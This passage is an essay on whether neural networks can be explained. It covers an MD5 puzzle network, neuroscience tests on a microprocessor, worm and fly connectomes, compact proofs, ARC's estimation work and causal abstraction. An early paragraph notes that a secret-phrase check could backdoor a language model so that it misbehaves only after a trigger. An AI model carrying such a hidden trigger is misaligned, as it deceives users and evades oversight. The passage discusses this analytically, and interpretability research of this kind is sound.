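By this point Alex understood the algorithm, how the network carries it out and where it goes wrong, but he still didn't know which input produces a 1. He could read the target hash from the biases, but he couldn't run MD5 backwards, so he had to guess inputs. There are about 4 × 10^18 strings of 13 lower-case letters and spaces alone. The puzzle contained small hints that the answer was two English words. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words, without success. Using a longer list, he found the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

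Knowing the algorithm helped a great deal, because it is much easier to test a phrase by calculating its MD5 hash than by running the whole network. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) counts 2,721 layers and points out that, once we know they compute MD5, we can recover the phrase without tracing 2,719 of them. But we can't work out the phrase from the algorithm alone, however well we understand it.

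The designers chose a function that is hard to reverse, whereas training on ordinary tasks gives a network no obvious reason to contain one. The puzzle was also easier to understand than a trained network in some ways, since it had whole-number weights, repeated blocks and a guessable purpose. Still, a person could add a similar check to a language model to make it misbehave only after a secret phrase. Someone who found and perfectly understood the check would know that such a phrase probably exists, but might not be able to work out what it is.

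### A processor running three games

Alex didn't know what he was looking for. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system that people already understood, to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to the same understanding. (Kording later wrote with Lillicrap about understanding neural networks.)

The researchers studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and can run real games.

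Engineers explain such a processor in layers. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small storage locations inside the chip. The circuit that adds numbers consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead towards this explanation.

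In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time by leaving each permanently switched on. They then started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. It stopped two games in 200 cases and only one game in 186. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

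Someone who got this result from a brain might conclude that some of the 186 transistors were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations that many programs use. Suppose a transistor helps the chip subtract, and *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that subtracts before showing its first picture. Among the three games, disabling the transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong*, but it would also stop any game outside the test that needs to subtract. The chip contains nothing about *Donkey Kong*, whose code is stored separately.

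The transistor counts as a cause under Woodward's test, since changing it changes whether the game starts. But the experiment doesn't show what the transistor does, which is the same problem Hu and colleagues described in zebra finches.

The other methods also found real patterns that revealed little about how the processor handles information. Five transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none directly controls brightness. A statistical method for estimating which regions influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps the results of its arithmetic. But for *Pitfall*, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of these followed the chip's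 clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.

Jonas and Kording think their experiments would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran, because each game uses many functions at once. They also lacked a good theory. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one, much as Alex could look for the steps of MD5 once he suspected it.

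The processor has an explanation that students can learn, but several respected methods missed it even with perfect data. This weakens the argument that because researchers have found so few short explanations of large networks, such networks probably don't have one. However, the processor has that explanation because a small team designed it in separate modules, whereas no one designs the inside of a trained network.

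The result also doesn't show that current methods must fail on networks. Jonas and Kording deliberately used ordinary methods and simulated only the games starting up. Interpretability researchers can choose much more revealing inputs, such as two sentences that differ only in whether they mention a prince or a princess. But the warning about removing parts applies directly to interpretability research, especially since other parts of a language model can make up for a missing one.

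### A worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of most of the connections between them since 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that a major gap remained in the nerve cord along the worm's underside. Yet *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) reported that nobody could simulate the whole nervous system of this worm or any other animal.

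The main reason they give is that the map shows which neurons connect but not how strong or fast the connections are. They quote two other neuroscientists, Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who held that nobody could work out the activity of even two neurons from the wiring diagram alone. The map also doesn't always show whether a neuron excites or inhibits the next one. This is like having a network's architecture without its weights. Reversing the signs of the four output weights in the ten-weight network makes it point to the larger number instead of the smaller one, but doesn't change the diagram of its connections.

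Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how the worm's neurons respond to one another, which the wiring map does not show. In 113 worms, they used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs showed a reliable response.

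The wiring partly predicted which neurons influenced each other, since directly connected neurons were more likely to do so than neurons several steps apart. But many directly connected pairs showed no detectable influence, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had hardly any wired route to them.

Randi and colleagues also built a model from the map, using the number of synapses (the contacts between neurons) to estimate the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Its predictions of response size had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair of neurons.

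Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through a synapse, so the map of synapses can't show this signalling. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, but several distant neurons responded strongly when the researchers activated it. Those responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that can't release many of these chemicals normally.

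Later work suggests that the wiring is more informative than these results imply. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that allows connections only where the map has synapses, but learns their strengths from recordings. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that the recordings came from the same 2023 atlas. Responses vary from worm to worm, so no model can predict them perfectly. On worms left out of its training, this model predicted the responses 92% as well as the experiments could reproduce them. It did much worse when the researchers shuffled the wiring, and allowing extra connections didn't help.

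This is strong evidence that the map contains useful information, since the shuffled version had just as many connections. It doesn't show that the map alone is enough, because the connection strengths came from recordings of activity. It also doesn't rule out signalling outside the synapses. A model that can only use wired routes might reproduce the effect of a drifting chemical by strengthening an indirect route between the same two neurons. The mutant worms are better evidence about how the signals travel.

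### A fly's brain on a computer

A fruit fly's wiring diagram can sometimes predict behaviour even with very rough estimates of the connection strengths it leaves out. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons of a fly's brain. Every neuron followed the same rule, adding up incoming signals and firing when the total passed a threshold. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. Whether a neuron's connections were excitatory or inhibitory depended on which chemical it was predicted to release.

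When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed also became active. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths.

The researchers then tested 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 of them would make a fly start to extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would have no effect, four did have one. The model was therefore right about 101 types, or 95%. However, predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%, so the overall score makes the model look better than it is. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that had an effect.

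Researchers had thought that certain taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, except when the sugar signal is strong, and experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

Some of the model's mistakes have a plausible explanation. The model failed to predict that activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that promotes feeding, so activating Phantom may release the third from inhibition. In the model, neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so the second neuron was not inhibiting the third to begin with. Shiu and colleagues also expect the model to do badly where chemicals act outside the synapses, as they do in the worm.

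Shiu and colleagues used more than the map to get these results. They already knew from earlier experiments which neurons detect sugar and which motor neuron moves the proboscis. They also mostly predicted whether one neuron activates another, which is easier than predicting the size of every response. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, therefore propose stimulating some neurons in the fly's brain and recording others to measure how strongly they affect each other.

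A map released in September 2026 covers a male fly's nerve cord as well as its brain, with more than 166,000 neurons (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). Within days, programmers had connected simulations of it to video games such as *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most didn't show a simulated fly turning what it senses into suitable movements. The *Beat Saber* program's creator admitted that it worked on only one piece of music and made little use of what was on the screen. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the map, so the fly's wiring hardly mattered. Without a comparison like Shiu and colleagues' shuffled connections, we can learn little from a successful performance about what the wiring contributed.

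People who study neural networks don't have most of these problems. The weights specify the strength and sign of every connection, the rule for each unit is exact, and no signals travel outside the listed connections. The worm and fly results therefore give little reason to think that a network's weights leave out anything that affects its outputs. Biologists are still trying to build an accurate simulation, which anyone with a network's weights already has. Haspel and colleagues regard such a simulation as only the first step, after which they would experiment on it to find out how the activity of its neurons produces things like memory and decisions.

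## Whether an explanation can beat checking cases one by one

A good explanation of a network should let people do something they can't do just by running it, or do the same thing with less work. Researchers have tried to measure this in two ways. One group asks how short a proof about a network's accuracy can be, and the Alignment Research Center asks how well someone can estimate that accuracy without running the network on examples.

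### Proofs of different lengths

The small transformers that return the largest of four numbers come from the first of these programmes. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, worked out how one of them finds the largest number, and confirmed that the others work the same way. The network's attention head gives each of the four numbers about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give to a number one smaller. It then copies what it attends to, so the number with the most attention gets the highest logit.

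This suggests a short argument for why the network is right. The hardest lists are those like (49, 50, 49, 49), where the other three numbers are each one below the largest. The 50 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 49, so it has about 53% of the total and the three 49s share the other 47%. On every other list, the largest number gets a larger share. If the network followed this account exactly, it would be right on all 16.8 million lists.

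The real network follows it only approximately. The network doesn't reliably copy numbers below about 7, for instance, although this matters only for the roughly 0.01% of lists in which every number is that small. The order of the numbers also has a slight effect. To prove anything about the real network, the researchers had to bound the harm all these departures could do.

Each of their proofs combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem states that, for any network of this design, the calculation never gives a figure higher than the network's true accuracy. The researchers then do the calculation on the weights of a particular network, and the number of arithmetic operations serves as the length of the proof. They tried 102 versions, including these three:

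| What the proof goes through | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 (1 billion) |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 (16,000) |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 (8,000) |

The first proof needs no understanding of the network, because it runs the network on every input. The second relies on a fact about this kind of transformer. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, such as (50, 10, 10, 20) and (50, 30, 30, 20), then it must also be right on (50, 10, 30, 20). The proof therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, which leaves fewer than 100,000 combinations. It assumes the worst possible order for each combination. This weakens the guarantee only slightly, because order has little effect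 on the network's output.

The third proof uses more of the explanation. Because attention rises steadily with a number's size, the researchers could treat all the numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about the group. They also took the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose two parts each add either 3 or −3 to a logit, but always with opposite signs, because both depend on the largest number. Together they add nothing, but a proof that considers them separately has to allow for −6. The researchers reduced this problem by moving most of what depends on the shared number into one of the two parts before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the proof guarantees only 35%.

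The unexplained dimensions are the numbers that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, even if they accepted all the structure that the proof relies on. Without any structure, they would have to look up 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million lists, or about a billion numbers, although the 8,320 weights also determine the behaviour. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which fits the idea that a short proof requires understanding.

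There is also some evidence that, among proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee. Some of the proofs treat the network's attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. This simplification is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the guarantees were tighter where it was more accurate. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the simplification accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

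*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends these compact proofs as a test for explanations that researchers have found by other means. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guarantee. The explanation is better if the guarantee is tight and the program has little to calculate.

The guarantees are weak. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows for errors on nearly 800,000 lists, but the network is wrong on fewer than 20,000. Running the network on a thousand random lists would usually give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy, though without certainty. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about the network.

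### How small errors spoil a proof

Multiplying several matrices together gives the amount of attention each number gets. The result is almost entirely one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would shorten the proof, but the proof would then have to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this worst-case limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

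As a simplified example, suppose a calculation has four steps, and each step adds together 32 errors of the same size. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and each step multiplies the error by about √32, or 5.7. If they all have the same sign, each step multiplies it by 32. After four steps, the typical error has grown about a thousandfold and the worst possible error more than a millionfold.

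People who understood why the errors cancel could use that reason in the proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, and that the errors cancel just because nothing makes them line up. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares this to the digits of π. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits to be zeros because they know of nothing that favours one digit over another, but ARC points out that this lack of structure is extremely hard to prove.

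Later work has mostly run into the same obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes one advance, in which a more detailed explanation of some networks that do group operations, such as modular addition, led to a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length. However, somebody had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. The paper shows how to construct such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's activations at many layers using a single set of patterns, called features.

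In such a proof, the error bound at each layer is the previous layer's bound, multiplied by the most the layer could magnify an error, plus any new error the layer adds. If every layer can triple an error and adds another 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.4, then 1.3, then 4.0. Some of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for only 30% of the features' total strength there, on average. The researchers raised this to 80% by training the crosscoder differently, but its reconstruction error increased by 20%. They can now prove something informative about single layers of a certain kind, but their guarantee for the whole model is still too loose to be informative.

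### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but doesn't think guarantees will ever be practical for large networks. A proof has to deal with every way the parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones. For example, to prove that one neuron makes another respond to curves, researchers must rule out a third neuron that cancels the effect. ARC proposes to assume that there is no such neuron until someone points one out. The conclusion may then be wrong, but researchers no longer have to rule out every possible coincidence to reach it. For one of Gross and colleagues' networks, ARC produced an estimate along the lines of the second proof that was much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs' guarantees.

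ARC now calls this a *mechanistic estimate*, meaning one deduced from a network's structure instead of generalised from examples. An ARC researcher, in a personal account of the organisation's work, admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The usual rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

The same account illustrates the rule with prime factors. Suppose we want to know whether more whole numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors or an odd number. We check 1,000 numbers at random and find 520 of the even kind and 480 of the odd kind. If we treat them as a sample, we conclude that the even kind leads by about 4% of the whole range, or roughly 43 million numbers. If we reason mechanistically, we start by assuming that neither kind is favoured and correct this only for the numbers we have checked, so we estimate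 that the even kind leads by 40 numbers in total.

The mechanistic estimate depends entirely on its starting assumption. ARC conjectures that, in mathematics and in networks generally, when an assumption like this fails, it fails for a structural reason that people could point out and add to the estimate. ARC has not shown that this holds for trained networks.

In 2025, ARC began to judge its estimates against random sampling. Eric (2025), in *ARC progress update*, credits this change for most of ARC's recent progress. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any amount of computation and given suitable advice about the network's structure, there is a mechanistic method whose average squared error is no higher than random sampling's.

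### Counting surprises

An estimate can be accurate without being a good explanation, so ARC has a second measure, called *surprise accounting*. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, similar to log-perplexity. ARC adds the surprises in the explanation itself, such as patterns that happen to fit, to the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

ARC demonstrates this with a logic circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations. Without an explanation, each output is treated as equally likely to be "true" or "false", which gives one bit of surprise per output and 256 bits in total.

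The last gate is an OR, which gives "true" for three of its four possible inputs. Noting this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. With that known, the 256 outputs carry log₂(4/3) bits each, and the total falls to about 107 bits. The lower half of the circuit is also a negation of the upper half, so one of the two is always true. Checking this takes 22 matches between the halves, at one bit each. The total is then 23 bits, because the outputs are fully predictable and add none.

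ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. This standard allows long explanations. If a network has memorised a thousand unrelated birth years, a table of the years is good enough unless someone finds an explanation with lower total surprise.

The totals in surprise accounting depend on what we assume could have happened instead. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, so if the last gate could equally have been any of them, noticing that it was an OR adds four bits. We have to choose the alternatives ourselves, both for a circuit and for a trained network. This makes surprise accounting less objective than its figures make it seem, though it is still useful for comparing explanations that start from the same assumptions.

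### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432

In January 2026, ARC published the AlgZoo networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones it has studied most are meant to find the position of the second-largest number in a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The hand-built ten-weight network takes only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

The trained ten-weight network does roughly the same subtraction. In each of its six linear regions, the difference between its logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the region. In four of the regions, a₀ and a₁ differ, but never in a way that could cause a mistake. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, so the coefficients there need to match, and they do to within about one part in 2,048.

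Because the match isn't perfect, the network switches its answer along a very slightly tilted line. It is wrong only about pairs in the sliver between that line and the correct one. A pair from the bell curve is equally likely to lie in any direction from (0, 0), so the error rate is the sliver's angle divided by a full turn, which is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to what ARC measured by running the network. Getting as close by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of pairs.

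The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise. ARC checked the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), which coefficient was larger in four regions (4 bits), and how closely the coefficients matched in the other two (11 bits each). Almost no surprise remains after these checks. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about 40 bits of optimisation, mostly to make the coefficients match, so it regards the network as fully understood.

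The next network has 32 weights and gives the right answer for about 98.5% of lists of three numbers. ARC's researchers could no longer treat every region separately, so they looked for approximate symmetries that let them handle several regions together. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the previous one. The analysis was good enough for its researchers to build by hand a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

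The 432-weight network correctly picks the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC understands parts of it well. For example, two of its 16 units together track the largest number so far. One approximately holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if none was positive), and the other holds how much the latest number exceeds it. If the list begins 3, 8, 5, these units hold 3 and 5 after the second number, because 8 is 5 more than 3. At the next step, the first unit adds those two values to get 8, and the second goes to zero because the new number, 5, is less than 8.

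Three more units use this running record to compute what the largest number would be if one particular recent number were missing. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number. In the list (4, 9, 7), leaving out the 4 or the 7 doesn't change the largest number, but leaving out the 9 changes it to 7, the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time.

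But the hand-built network has 22 units, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 units to them. ARC had explained five units, and the other 11 are more densely connected. ARC also hadn't worked out how much its approximations matter, and the errors grow as the units become more complicated. ARC concludes that its explanation is incomplete because nobody can calculate the network's accuracy from it.

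Sampling is hard to beat here. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so testing 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million. The resulting estimate of the accuracy would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. ARC challenged others to find a mechanistic method that does as well with the same amount of computation. The method has to work on average across many slightly altered copies of the network, so that a lucky guess about one network doesn't count.

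### What has happened since

No one appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. One reader soon found a formula that accounts for 99% of the variation in four of the units, using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, but only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour. Keane studied which units are inactive when the two largest numbers arrive, because each pattern of inactive units leaves a single linear formula. He wrote that there was "definitely more to the picture" than he understood. To meet the challenge, someone would still have to deduce the patterns from the weights and use them to calculate the accuracy.

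In June 2026, ARC still described this kind of estimation as challenging even for tiny trained networks. It plans to start with networks with random weights, then adapt its methods with each step of training.

Random networks are easier because we can use statistics instead of working out what each weight is for. Suppose a unit receives two independent inputs from a standard bell curve, multiplies them by 3 and 4, adds the results and applies ReLU. The weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so we can calculate the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 2, without trying any inputs. In later layers, the values no longer follow bell curves exactly and are not independent, so the method has to track the most important deviations.

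ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* applies this approach to plain layered networks. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its method was sometimes as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the operations. The advantage was even greater for rare events. We can learn almost nothing from N random samples about an event that happens much less often than once in N runs. With similar computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. For anyone worried about rare but disastrous behaviour, this matters more than a better estimate of average accuracy.

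The advantage of calculating from the weights over sampling depends on the network's shape. ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks. In the first phase, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then made the networks four times as wide and half as deep. 504aldo, a contestant in the second phase, reported in *Everything we tried* that calculation from the weights now beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on a score that combines error and computation. Calculation can therefore do much better than checking cases, but so far mainly for wide, fairly shallow, untrained networks.

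### Good predictions that nobody can explain

A random network has no learned algorithm, so an accurate estimate of its output can't show that anyone understands such an algorithm. Supporters can reply that random networks are only a first step, and that accurate estimates for trained networks would have to use whatever structure training has created. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, suggests on these grounds that the matching sampling principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

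The contest gives some reason to doubt that definition. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry reports that multiplying one analytic method's answer by a constant of about 0.992 improves it threefold. Two teams found the constant by trial and error, and nobody could derive it. Similarly, 504aldo needed a quantity that would have taken too much computation to calculate, and found that it was roughly proportional to one already available, with a single constant for each layer. Using this relationship roughly halved the error of the estimates, but 504aldo, whose code was all written by an AI model, couldn't say why the two quantities are related.

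These methods predict well from the weights, but parts of them work for reasons their users don't know. ARC evidently distinguishes predicting well from understanding, since its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve a separate prize for the method that "most improves our understanding". ARC also says there that it is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models.

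Surprise accounting might penalise such constants, since each one is a free choice that happened to work. It would not penalise an explanation for being unreadable, so an explanation with very low total surprise could still consist of millions of numbers that only a computer can use. ARC accepts this, and hopes eventually to find explanations automatically. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

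Suppose a program reads a model's weights and proves that the model does something dangerous on fewer than one in a trillion of the inputs it is likely to receive. The proof is too long for anyone to read. On Hempel's account, it could still explain this general fact, because it deduces the fact from the weights. On Wilkenfeld's, the people who ran the program would understand little more than before, because they know only how to run it. Both verdicts seem right about different things. An engineer could reasonably rely on the proof, but if someone changed the model or used it for something else, the engineer would not know what to expect without running the program again.

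A mechanistic estimate would give the engineer less than this, because it could be wrong even if every step followed ARC's rules. Its accuracy would depend largely on whether the program had the right advice about the model's structure, and ARC's researchers don't yet know what form that advice should take. One idea is based on AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, so a short program and a random seed determine its weights. But getting from these to any fact about its play takes an enormous amount of computation. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

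Finding this advice in finished weights may be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. The weights of a network scrambled this way would be no more useful than the ability to run the network. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each new piece of structure as it forms during training.

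## Whether one network has one correct explanation

Two teams of researchers explained how the same network does the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they described inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case in *Evaluating Explanations* to ask how to choose between such accounts. A network's weights may allow several correct explanations. If they allow only one, at least one team made a mistake, and the remaining work is to find the right account.

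### Putnam's rock

Philosophers met an extreme form of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out his argument and replies to it.

A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. Let s₁ be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range in the second, and so on up to s₇. If "A" means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and "B" means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B,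 A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does. By grouping the minutes differently, we could match the rock to any other automaton that takes no inputs.

Chalmers replied that the match must also hold for what would have happened under other conditions. If the automaton goes from A to B, then whenever the rock is in a state we call A, it must go on to a state we call B, however it got there. The same must hold for states of the automaton that never came up in those seven minutes. The rock fails this test because, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state we call neither A nor B.

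He then showed that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. The first machine doesn't test for primes. But if we give it a dial with enough settings and a record of every input so far, we can match its states to those of the prime-tester for every possible sequence of inputs. Each sequence leaves a different record, so we can work out for ourselves what state the prime-tester would be in after that sequence and label the record with that state.

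Chalmers therefore added that different parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the object, which can vary independently. An object could get round this condition only if every part contained a record of every other part, so a system with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as large after 100 steps. Under this condition, very few objects carry out any given complex computation. Chalmers still accepted that one object can carry out several computations at once, and that which one we describe may depend on our purposes.

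### Swapping one variable

We can run a neural network on any input and change any number in the computation, so we can easily find out what it would have done under different conditions. *Causal abstraction* uses such changes to test whether a network implements an algorithm. The network passes if we can match its states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching state.

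In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study a task with four items, grouped into a first and a second pair. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. A natural algorithm computes two variables, L for whether the first two items are the same and R for whether the last two are, and outputs "yes" if L and R are equal.

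For the items (A, A, B, C), L is true, R is false and the output is "no". For (D, E, F, F), L is false, R is true and the output is again "no". If we put L from the second run into the first, L and R are both false, so the algorithm outputs "yes". To test whether certain units in a network hold L, we can copy their values from the second run into the first. If they do hold L, the network should switch to "yes", which it didn't answer in either original run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

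A variable may also be spread over several units. For example, if true is 1 and false is 0, one unit might hold L + R and another L − R. L is then half the sum of the two units' values. For the input (A, A, B, C), both units hold 1, and changing L to 0 without affecting R requires changing both to 0. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the units' values as new numbers. They swap some of these numbers and then convert the result back into unit values. The map in this example is linear because it needs only sums and differences, but the definition of causal abstraction allows maps of any complexity.

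### 45,000 explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could try every possible circuit in it, and they found 85 that reproduce its answers perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

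The researchers also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both.

One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, giving 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). It computes OR if we count it as "on" at 1 or more, and AND if we count it as "on" only at 2.

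As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decrease was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

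These numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Some of the ambiguity arises because the researchers described every unit as a logic gate. The unit in the example simply adds up its inputs, and describing it that way is exact and avoids the choice between OR and AND. A circuit also passes their test if it gives the right answers by itself, even if the whole network doesn't rely on it, as with the six pieces that were enough to produce "her" after "The princess lost". Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to show that a component makes no causal difference before leaving it out. Such a test would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

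### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result. If the alignment map can be as complicated as we like, then under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task. The most important assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for every possible answer, some setting of the layer produces it.

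Roughly, the map can then recover the whole input from the layer and calculate whatever variables the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can produce a setting that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map does nearly all the computation, and the layer is mainly a record of the input, like the record in Chalmers's machine that only outputs zero. Chalmers's demand for separate parts doesn't rule out such a map, because the map can mix all the units together before dividing them into parts.

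Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the two names. With a complicated enough map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A model with random weights can't do the task, so a perfect match is not evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

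### Limiting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps gave more sensible results for the largest model, since the match became nearly perfect only towards the end of training and roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as evidence that the model stores the information linearly, but admit they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even they may add something the model lacks. There is also evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss.

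Philosophers have proposed similar limits for physical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes one proposal that prefers the match for which the shortest program can turn the physical description into the computational one. Another, by Anderson and Piccinini, requires that the exact physical state reveal no more about the course of the computation than the matching computational state does. Putnam's rock also fails this test, because its exact state reveals which minute it is, and therefore how far the sequence has progressed, whereas the state "A" could occur in any of four minutes.

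Someone has to choose how complicated the map may be, and the weights don't determine that limit. Comparing trained and untrained networks can rule out maps that work just as well on random weights, but several maps could remain.

### Testing new interventions

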